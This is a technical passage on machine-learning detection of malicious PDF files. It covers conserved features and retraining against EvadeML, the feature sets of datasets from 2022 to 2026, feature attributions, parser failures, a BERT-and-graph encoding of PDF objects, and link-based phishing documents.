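Features that did not change in successful variants may be essential, or may simply never have needed changing. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for the features that have to stay. They define *conserved features* as those that evasion attacks leave unchanged. For SL2013, these are paths whose objects EvadeML cannot delete or replace without losing the malicious function. They borrowed the idea from epidemiology, where vaccine researchers look for regions of a virus that stay the same as it evolves.

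They looked for conserved paths in 40 of the 500 malicious files, in three steps:

1. They deleted the object or objects at each path and opened the result in a sandbox. If the sandbox still detected the attack, the path was not conserved.
2. They replaced the objects at each remaining path with one from a benign document and tested again. If the attack still worked, the path was not conserved either.
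3. They merged the 40 lists into one. If at least three times as many files could do without a path as needed it, they dropped the path and everything that depended on it.

Under the third rule, a path that 10 files need stays on the list if 29 files can do without it, but is removed if 30 can.

In the greeting file, deleting or replacing the script at `/OpenAction/JS` would remove the message, so that path would pass both tests. The second step filters out objects that a reader program needs but whose contents don't matter, such as a page size.

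The second step is arguably too strict for SL2013's encoding, because replacing an object usually leaves its path in place. The first step can also miss scripts that the attack uses. If a file has two scripts that can each launch the attack, deleting them one at a time never stops it, so neither path counts as conserved.

Of SL2013's 6,087 features, eight remained:

| Path | What it leads to | Where it occurs in benign files |
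|---|---|---|
| `/Pages` | The list of pages | Practically everywhere |
| `/Names` | An index of named items, such as scripts or attachments | Many files without scripts |
| `/Names/JavaScript` | The part of the index for scripts | Files with scripts in the index |
| `/Names/JavaScript/Names` | The entries in that part | Files with scripts in the index |
| `/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS` | The text of a script | Files with scripts in the index |
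| `/OpenAction` | The action on opening | Also files that open at a chosen page |
| `/OpenAction/S` | The type of that action | Files with any kind of opening action |
| `/OpenAction/JS` | The text of a script | Files that run a script on opening |

Hidost has seven conserved features, the same ones except `/OpenAction/S`. For PDFrate, Tong and colleagues used a binary version that records only whether each feature is present, because they had no way to define conservation for counts and lengths. They deleted the object at each conserved path and noted which features changed from 1 to 0. The four that changed were `count_javascript`, `count_js`, `count_page` and `count_box_other`, which counts page boxes of unusual size.

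The PDFrate list is less convincing than the others. Deleting a necessary object also removes some features, but this doesn't show that the exploit needs those features. For example, no script needs page boxes of unusual size. Xu and colleagues had also found that the reader ran scripts without the `/JavaScript` keyword, so `count_javascript` may not be conserved.

### Accurate features and conserved features

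Training data alone is not enough to identify conserved features. In SL2013's training data, `/Names/JavaScript/Names/JS` and `/Names/JavaScript/Names/S` always occurred together, so the two were statistically identical. The first leads to the code and is conserved, but EvadeML could delete the second, which gives the type of action, without stopping the attack.

Tong and colleagues compared the eight conserved features with eight chosen for accuracy. They obtained the second set by training a linear SVM with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Only three features were in both sets. To get all eight conserved features, they had to relax the penalty until the SVM kept 510 features.

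The next table compares classifiers built from these sets, along with several others that Tong and colleagues retrained. All except the second, a linear SVM, use SL2013's method. The second column gives the number of test files, out of 100, for which EvadeML found no variant that evaded the classifier. The third gives the area under the ROC curve on 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign unaltered files.

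| Classifier | EvadeML failed, of 100 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,087 features | 16 | Over 0.999 |
| Eight features chosen for accuracy | 20 | Over 0.99 |
| Eight conserved features | 100 | Just under 0.95 |
| All features, retrained on EvadeML's files | 96 | Over 0.999 |
| All features, retrained on simulated attacks | 60 | Over 0.99 |
| The same, with conserved features fixed | 87 | Well over 0.99 |
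| The same, with mimicry vectors added | 94 | Well over 0.99 |

EvadeML never evaded the classifier that used only conserved features, but Tong and colleagues point out that this was almost guaranteed, because they had kept only the features that EvadeML's operations could not remove. The classifier's area under the ROC curve is more informative. It was just under 0.95, which is high for eight features but far too low for a mail gateway.

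### False alarms from documents with scripts

The eight features describe very little of a file. If every file has `/Pages` and each longer path occurs only with the shorter ones it extends, there are at most 25 possible vectors. The greeting file has `/Pages`, `/OpenAction`, `/OpenAction/S` and `/OpenAction/JS`. An exploit that runs a script on opening and has no name index has the same four, so a classifier using only these features cannot flag the exploit without also flagging the greeting file.

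Tong and colleagues report that the conserved-feature classifier did relatively poorly at the low false positive rates a real detector needs. The size of the problem depends on how many benign files contain scripts. At the rate in PJScan's collection, flagging every file with a script would cause about 24,000 false alarms per million benign files, though the eight paths would not cover some of those scripts.

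SL2013 had kept its false alarms down largely with the help of incidental features, which an attacker can copy.

### Retraining with the conserved features fixed

Tong and colleagues responded by keeping all the features and using the conserved ones to make retraining more realistic. They first retrained SL2013 on files that EvadeML had produced. In each round, they ran EvadeML on 40 malicious files, added the results to the training data with the label "malicious", and trained again. After ten rounds, EvadeML could no longer evade the classifier with any of the 40, and it failed on 96 of the 100 test files. The process took about six days, mostly because a sandbox had to open every variant.

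Altering feature vectors directly avoids the sandbox. For each malicious vector x₀, a program searches for an altered vector x that would

minimise f(x) + λ · c(x₀, x),

where f is the classifier's score, c is the cost of the features changed, and λ sets how much that cost matters. Retraining on such vectors was much less effective, with EvadeML failing on 60 files. Tong and colleagues concluded that the simulated attacker was too powerful. It could delete the path to the script and so get a low score, although no real attack would survive this. The retrained classifier then had to learn that vectors without an exploit were malicious.

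They therefore added a condition:

xᵢ = x₀ᵢ for every conserved feature i.

With it, the number of files on which EvadeML failed rose from 60 to 87. Adding 4,496 mimicry vectors, each combining all the paths of a benign file with all those of a malicious one, raised the number to 94. The area under the curve on unaltered files stayed well above 0.99.

These results are stronger evidence than those for the 2012 defence of PDFrate, which Smutz and Stavrou trained and tested on the same simulated attack. The 94% classifier was trained only on simulated vectors and then tested on real files from a different attack program. The 96% classifier had an easier test, because its training and test files were variants made by the same program with the same three benign documents. The two results differ by only two files out of 100.

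Retraining on mimicry vectors alone also helped a good deal, so conserved features were not the only cause of the improvement. However, it left the median score of the altered files barely above the threshold for "malicious". With the conserved features fixed, the median was close to 1, so a typical file's score would have to fall further before the file was classified as benign.

### Dependence on the exploits in the sample

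The conserved features depend heavily on the sample. All 500 of Xu and colleagues' files exploited one of two vulnerabilities in Adobe's JavaScript functions, CVE-2007-5659 (333 files) or CVE-2009-0927 (167 files). An exploit that calls such a function needs a script, and the eight features are mainly paths to scripts. A sample of attacks through faulty fonts would presumably have given paths to fonts instead.

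Fewer than 5% of the 10,980 Contagio files passed all the selection tests, which required a file to run in Adobe Reader 8.1.1 and contact the internet in the sandbox. Some malicious PDFs use built-in features rather than exploit a programming error, and for these the JavaScript paths on the list are not conserved.

Even within the sample, files needed different paths. An exploit that starts through `/OpenAction` can do without the name index, and 2 of the 2,859 variants that evaded SL2013 had lost `/Names`. Four had lost `/OpenAction/S`. The rule for merging the 40 lists can keep a path that many files don't need, and it removes paths that only a small minority need. Using a common list during retraining is therefore an approximation, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

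The list also depends on which changes EvadeML tests. It tests deletions and replacements, but does not systematically test starting the same script from another place, such as a page or a bookmark. An exploit that starts from a page can lack all the JavaScript paths among the eight, and these features would then tell a classifier little more than that the document has pages.

Tong and colleagues published the final version of their work in 2019 as *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. In the 2017 version, they had described it as a case study of one classifier and one attack program and called for tests on other malware. Their procedure for finding conserved features is more general than the eight paths it produced, because a defender can rerun it on new exploits if a sandbox can detect whether each attack still works.

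## Encodings used by PDF detectors from 2020 to 2026

Many PDF detectors of the 2020s still use marker counts and sizes, the kind of encoding that PDFrate and Malware Slayer introduced in 2012, and most of them still use decision trees. The structural paths of SL2013 and Hidost are now used mainly in research on making classifiers harder to evade. PJScan's token sequences have no obvious successor, since public datasets from 2022 and 2026 count the script markers in each file but include nothing about the scripts' code.

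### The feature list of CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022* dataset has 10,025 records, 5,557 malicious and 4,468 benign. The institute says it has 37 features in one place and 32 in another, while the paper by Issakhani and colleagues, who built the dataset, describes 28. They extracted the features with PDFiD and PyMuPDF, a library that parses the document. The table compares the institute's list with PDFrate's 135 documented features and PDFiD's counts.

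| Features in the CIC list | PDFrate | PDFiD |
|---|---|---|
| File size, characters in the title, fonts, images, average stream size | Yes | No |
| Markers `obj`, `stream`, `endstream`, `xref`, `trailer`, `startxref` | Yes | Yes |
| `/JS`, `/JavaScript`, `/AcroForm`, `/ObjStm` | Yes | Yes |
| Disguised names | Separate counts for seven names | Separate count for each name |
| Encryption, `/OpenAction`, `/AA`, `/Launch`, `/XFA`, `/JBIG2Decode`, `/RichMedia` | No | Yes |
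| `/URI` (a link) and `/submitForm` | No | When it counts every name |
| Presence of text, cross-reference entries, compression filters | No | No |

The CIC list omits most metadata features, which made up more than half of PDFrate's documented features, and keeps only the length of the title and the total size of the metadata. It also omits PDFrate's 15 position features. Instead, it counts more of the names that make a PDF reader do something, such as `/Launch`, which can start another program. These counts are more directly related to an attack than the number of digits in an author's name, but an attacker can still raise them.

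### How the "evasive" files got their name

Issakhani and colleagues built the dataset because they distrusted detectors' near-perfect scores on Contagio. When they extracted their 28 features, 44% of Contagio's records were duplicates. Both `/JavaScript` and `/OpenAction` appeared in 74% of the malicious files, compared with 0.07% of the benign files. By these figures, a rule that flagged every file with both markers would classify about 86% of the collection correctly.

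Removing duplicates left 3,223 distinct records from the 11,173 malicious Contagio files (29%) and 8,268 from the 9,109 benign files (91%). The 20,000 malicious files that the researchers had also collected from VirusTotal yielded 4,868 distinct records. Two files count as duplicates here if their feature values agree, even if their bytes differ.

They then divided the records into two groups by similarity using k-means clustering, which Malware Slayer's makers had used to choose keywords. A malicious record counted as evasive if it landed in the group associated with benign files, and the researchers selected unusual benign records in the same way. So "evasive" means that a file's feature values were unusual for its class. Nobody changed these files to get past a detector, and the people who wrote them may not have been trying to evade one.

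This method also tends to select labelling errors, because a harmless document that VirusTotal's scanners wrongly flagged would resemble the benign files. The published numbers are hard to reconcile with the description. The researchers wanted files that did not cluster with the majority of their class, yet the dataset's 5,557 malicious records are more than two thirds of the 8,091 distinct ones. Either the final set includes some files that did cluster with that majority, or the clustering separated the classes badly.

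### Twelve numbers for the shape of a tree

In 2023, *A Feature Set of Small Size for the PDF Malware Detection* went further than the CIC list by leaving out markers altogether. Its 12 features describe only the shape of the object tree, for example its depth, number of leaves and average number of children per node. A random forest using them reached 99.75% accuracy on Contagio, the only collection tested.

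So little information may have been enough because the forest learned to recognise a few large families of nearly identical files. The published quartiles for the number of leaves were 71, 158 and 188 among benign trees. All three were 10 among malicious trees, so at least half of those had exactly ten leaves. Liu and Nicholas concede that an attacker can defeat these features by inserting, deleting or changing part of the tree.

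### Forests with feature attributions

Recent papers often explain a detector with *SHAP values*, a measure from game theory. The method reveals a file's features to the model one at a time and averages, over every possible order, how much each one changes the output. Features that carry the same information share its effect on the output. Suppose a model scores a file 0.5 with no features revealed and 0.9 with the count of `/JS`, of `/JavaScript`, or of both. Whichever count comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a SHAP value of 0.2.

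*An Ensemble Machine Learning Framework for Malicious PDF Detection* (Uddaula, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a random forest trained on the CIC dataset, with a reported accuracy of 99.48%. The counts of `/JavaScript` and `/JS` had the highest SHAP values, and metadata size and `startxref` also ranked high. The researchers conclude that the accuracy comes from relevant security features and not from a bias in the dataset. SHAP values cannot show this, because they describe which features a model uses, not why those features differ between malicious and benign files. `startxref` is a bookkeeping marker that software normally adds once each time it saves a file by appending to it, and no exploit needs a particular number of them.

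*RIT-PDFMal-2026* (Alani and Damiani, 2026) uses newer data: 11,102 malicious files that came from VirusTotal between 2017 and 2025, and 13,235 benign files that a crawler collected from websites. Most of its 42 columns hold the same counts as PDFiD. The best classifier was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. It reached 99.49%, slightly ahead of a random forest.

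The four features with the highest SHAP values were the count of `/JavaScript`, whether the file contains at least 50 characters of text, the file's size, and the count of `/JS`. The text and size features are incidental features of the kind PDFrate relied on in 2012. Small size counted as a sign of malice even though Alani and Damiani had limited the benign files to between 25 kB and 1.5 MB to match the malicious ones.

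Three of their features, including `Acroform`, were zero in every file. For `Acroform` this is implausible across more than 24,000 documents, because PDF forms are common and the dataset contains `/XFA` markers, which belong to forms. The standard spells the name `/AcroForm`, so the extraction program probably searched for the wrong capitalisation. The classifier ignored the column, and the mistake did not show in its accuracy.

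### What removing duplicates did to the scores

Jaiswal and Granmo (2026), in *Leveraging Interpretable Tsetlin Machine for PDF Malware Detection*, used the same dataset but removed records with identical feature values, which left only a fifth of the malicious records.

| | Duplicates kept (Alani and Damiani) | Duplicates removed (Jaiswal and Granmo) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious records | 11,102 | 2,222 |
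| Benign records | 13,235 | 13,149 |
| XGBoost accuracy | 99.49% | 97.37% |
| Malicious files missed | 0.9% | about 3.4% |
| Benign files flagged | 0.18% | about 2.5% |

The last two numbers in the right-hand column are calculated from the published accuracy and average recall. Duplicates probably don't explain the whole difference, because Jaiswal and Granmo also discarded most of the benign training records to balance the classes, which tends to cause more false alarms. But the direction of the difference is what one would expect from a random split, since with duplicates included, most malicious test files had an exact copy of their feature vector in the training data.

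Their own detector is a *Tsetlin machine*, which learns readable rules such as "many `/JavaScript` markers and no text" and classifies files by a vote among them. It missed 7.0% of the malicious files, about twice as many as XGBoost, but still had the highest accuracy, 98.02%, because 86% of the files were benign and it flagged only 1.1% of those. For one benign file, the most influential feature was whether the document was encrypted, which had no weight in Alani and Damiani's XGBoost model. Feature rankings thus depend on the learning algorithm as well as on the malware.

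*PDFInspect* brought back most of what the CIC list had dropped. Its 170 features include marker positions, image-size groups and character counts for metadata fields. Some have the same names as in PDFrate, such as `image_totalpx`, although the paper does not cite PDFrate. *PDFInspect* also adds statistics on which words occur together on a page. With these features, a random forest reached 97.5% and a newer type of neural network reached 99.3%.

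*PDFInspect* also claims 10 to 20% better robustness than earlier methods but reports no test on altered files. The other detectors built on counts or tree shape were not tested on files changed to evade detection, or on a collection other than the one that supplied the training data. The thesis *Increased evasion resilience in modern PDF malware detectors* applied known evasion methods to a reproduction of a recent detector that nobody had tested this way, and several of the methods worked.

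### Malformed files as a warning sign

One of PDFrate's six strongest features was the mismatch between the `stream` and `endstream` counts. The CIC and RIT datasets contain both counts but not their difference. A decision tree tests one count at a time, so it cannot directly check whether the two are equal. Alani and Damiani found the counts highly correlated, so the second adds little information to a tree that already has the first.

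They also noticed that many malicious files give an impossible version number, such as 5, when the highest valid version is 2.0. Most reader programs open these files without a warning. Some malicious files give a page count of zero. Their software could not extract features from 141 of 11,243 malicious files (1.25%) and 7 of 13,242 benign ones (0.05%). Damage, measured roughly by these failures, was about 24 times as common among the malicious files, but the researchers discarded the damaged files before training the classifier.

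The Contagio files that Liu and Nicholas used point the other way. Their parser, pdfrw, failed on about 18% of the benign files and only 1.5% of the malicious ones. The likely explanation is that the parser could not cope with some ordinary documents. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, ran six common parsers over about 65,000 files and found how much they differ:

| Parser | Files on which it failed |
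|---|---|
| MuPDF | 238 |
| QPDF | 592 |
| Poppler (used by PJScan and SL2013) | 632 |
| pdfminer | 937 |
| pdfrw | 4,640 |
| borb | 5,971 |

A parsing failure can therefore be caused by the parser as well as the file, so designers who treat it as a sign of malice need to know how often their parser fails on harmless documents. PDFrate avoided this problem by comparing two marker counts, which doesn't require a parser. But an attacker can correct a mismatch between the counts unless the exploit depends on it, as some exploits of parsing bugs do.

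### Objects as sentences

Liu and colleagues, at Wuhan University and Tulane University, wanted an encoding that describes what each PDF object does and how it connects to the others. They borrowed the idea from program analysis, where researchers translate machine code into a uniform notation and graph which blocks lead to which.

Their parser, Poir, scans the file for objects instead of relying on the cross-reference table. It repairs errors, for example by closing an unfinished string or adding an empty object where a reference points to a missing one. It did not stop on any of the 65,000 files, but it may still read them differently from Adobe Reader. The repairs also erase some of the irregularities that PDFrate used as evidence.

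Each entry of an object becomes a line with the object's number, the entry's name, the type of its value, and the value itself. The Catalog of the greeting file would become:

```
1-0, /Type, name, /Catalog
1-0, /Pages, ref, 2-0
1-0, /OpenAction, dict, (blank)
1-0, /OpenAction/S, name, /JavaScript
1-0, /OpenAction/JS, str, (app.alert("Hello!");)
```

The lines then become a sentence of five words, each made of a name and a type:

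```
Type_name Pages_ref OpenAction_dict OpenAction/S_name OpenAction/JS_str
```

The names inside an object keep a short version of SL2013's structural paths. The encoding drops the values, including the script, so it captures an object's meaning only through which entries the object has and what types of value they hold. If the script were in a separate stream, the last word would end in `_ref` instead of `_str`. Liu and colleagues consider this difference useful because simple benign scripts may appear directly in the action, while malicious ones are often in a stream. The standard allows both, so an attacker can choose either.

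A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers trained BERT, a model from 2018, on two exercises that need no labels. It had to guess words hidden from a sentence and to judge whether one object refers to another. A *graph neural network* then updates the numbers of each object v using those of its neighbours u, the objects connected to it by references:

h′(v) = MLP((1 + ε) · h(v) + Σ h(u)).

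Here h is an object's list of numbers, ε is a learned weight and MLP is a small neural network. After two such rounds, an object's numbers also depend on objects two references away. The classifier labels the document using the whole graph.

### Results on newer and altered files

Liu and colleagues trained every classifier on Contagio, then tested each one on other Contagio files and on a second collection of about 21,000 malicious files from the CIC dataset's sources and 24,000 benign files from the internet. They also altered files by reverse mimicry and confirmed in a sandbox that the attacks still worked.

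| Classifier | Accuracy on Contagio | Accuracy on second collection | Benign files flagged in second collection | Reverse mimicry files caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on text from both collections | 99.93% | 96.62% | 4.8% | 100% |
| BERT trained on text from Contagio only | 99.90% | 94.40% | 8.6% | 42% |
| General-purpose OpenAI model | 99.99% | 97.31% | 3.6% | 32% |
| SL2013's paths, retrained with conserved features | 97.58% | 92.04% | 12.6% | over 50% |
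| SL2013's paths, trained for provable robustness | 99.15% | 85.15% | 25.3% | over 50% |

The paper emphasises the top row, which has a false positive rate of 0.07% on Contagio. But that version of BERT had already been trained on the text of the second collection, including the test files, though not on their labels. A mail gateway can't train on attachments it hasn't received yet, so the version trained only on Contagio is the fairer comparison. It detected fewer reverse mimicry files than the two classifiers that used SL2013's paths, but it raised fewer false alarms.

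All five classifiers did worse on the second collection, mainly because they flagged more benign files. Training on SL2013's paths for robustness made this problem much worse. One of the two classifiers trained that way flagged a quarter of the benign files, too many for use in any mail gateway. Contagio's benign files date from 2013 or earlier, and ordinary documents have changed since then.

An experiment on the best version gives stronger evidence that the graph helps. When Liu and colleagues averaged the numbers for all objects instead of using the references between them, accuracy hardly changed, but the detector went from catching 100% of reverse mimicry files to catching none. Averaging hides a small malicious part among hundreds of ordinary objects, as PDFrate's totals do.

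The researchers also attacked the classifier by making up to 1,000 changes to each file's graph, and the best version of the classifier still caught 98% or more. These attacks altered graphs or lists of numbers without producing PDF files. Reverse mimicry produces real files, but it doesn't use the classifier's output. Liu and colleagues did not run a search like EvadeML, which would be a harder test.

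### Links in place of exploits

The attacks have also changed. A PDF that only has to persuade someone to click doesn't need a script or a bug in the reader program. Alani and Damiani summarise a 2025 report by the security company Kaspersky that describes PDF files with forms asking for private information, fake CAPTCHA tests, and pictures that look like videos with a play button. The last two lead to harmful websites. The report also describes files that pose as invoices, which may carry malware.

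Smutz and Stavrou counted such documents as benign in 2012. If the scanners that label a newer collection flag them, "malicious" covers a wider range of files than it did for PDFrate, so accuracies from 2012 and 2026 do not measure performance on the same task.

It is unclear how common the new kind of file is. Alani and Damiani observe a rise in links that lead to further malicious downloads, but they don't say how many of their 11,102 malicious files used such links. Liu and colleagues call PDFs the most common malicious attachment in phishing campaigns, citing a 2022 infographic from the US government's cybersecurity agency. That claim doesn't separate files with links from files with exploits, and neither paper counts *QR codes*, square barcodes that a phone's camera turns into a web address.

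A phishing document with one link and no script has zero `/JS`, `/JavaScript` and `/OpenAction` markers, so the strongest features in the recent rankings count as evidence that it is harmless. It also lacks the JavaScript paths that Tong and colleagues identified as conserved, because the attack doesn't use JavaScript. A clickable link does need a `/URI` action. The CIC and RIT datasets count that marker, and it is among the ten strongest features in Alani and Damiani's model, where more links suggest that a file is malicious. But research papers and invoices also contain many links, and the count is the same whether they lead to a publisher or to a fake login page.

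A QR code stores the address in the pixels of an image, so it doesn't need even that marker. A detector that counts images registers just one more image.

In both cases the address is the most important part of the file. The counts omit it, and the encoding by Liu and colleagues would record that an object has a `/URI` entry containing text but drop the text. An attacker can register a new address cheaply, so the address would be a poor feature to memorise. A detector could instead check where the address leads, but this requires information from outside the file, which none of these encodings contains.
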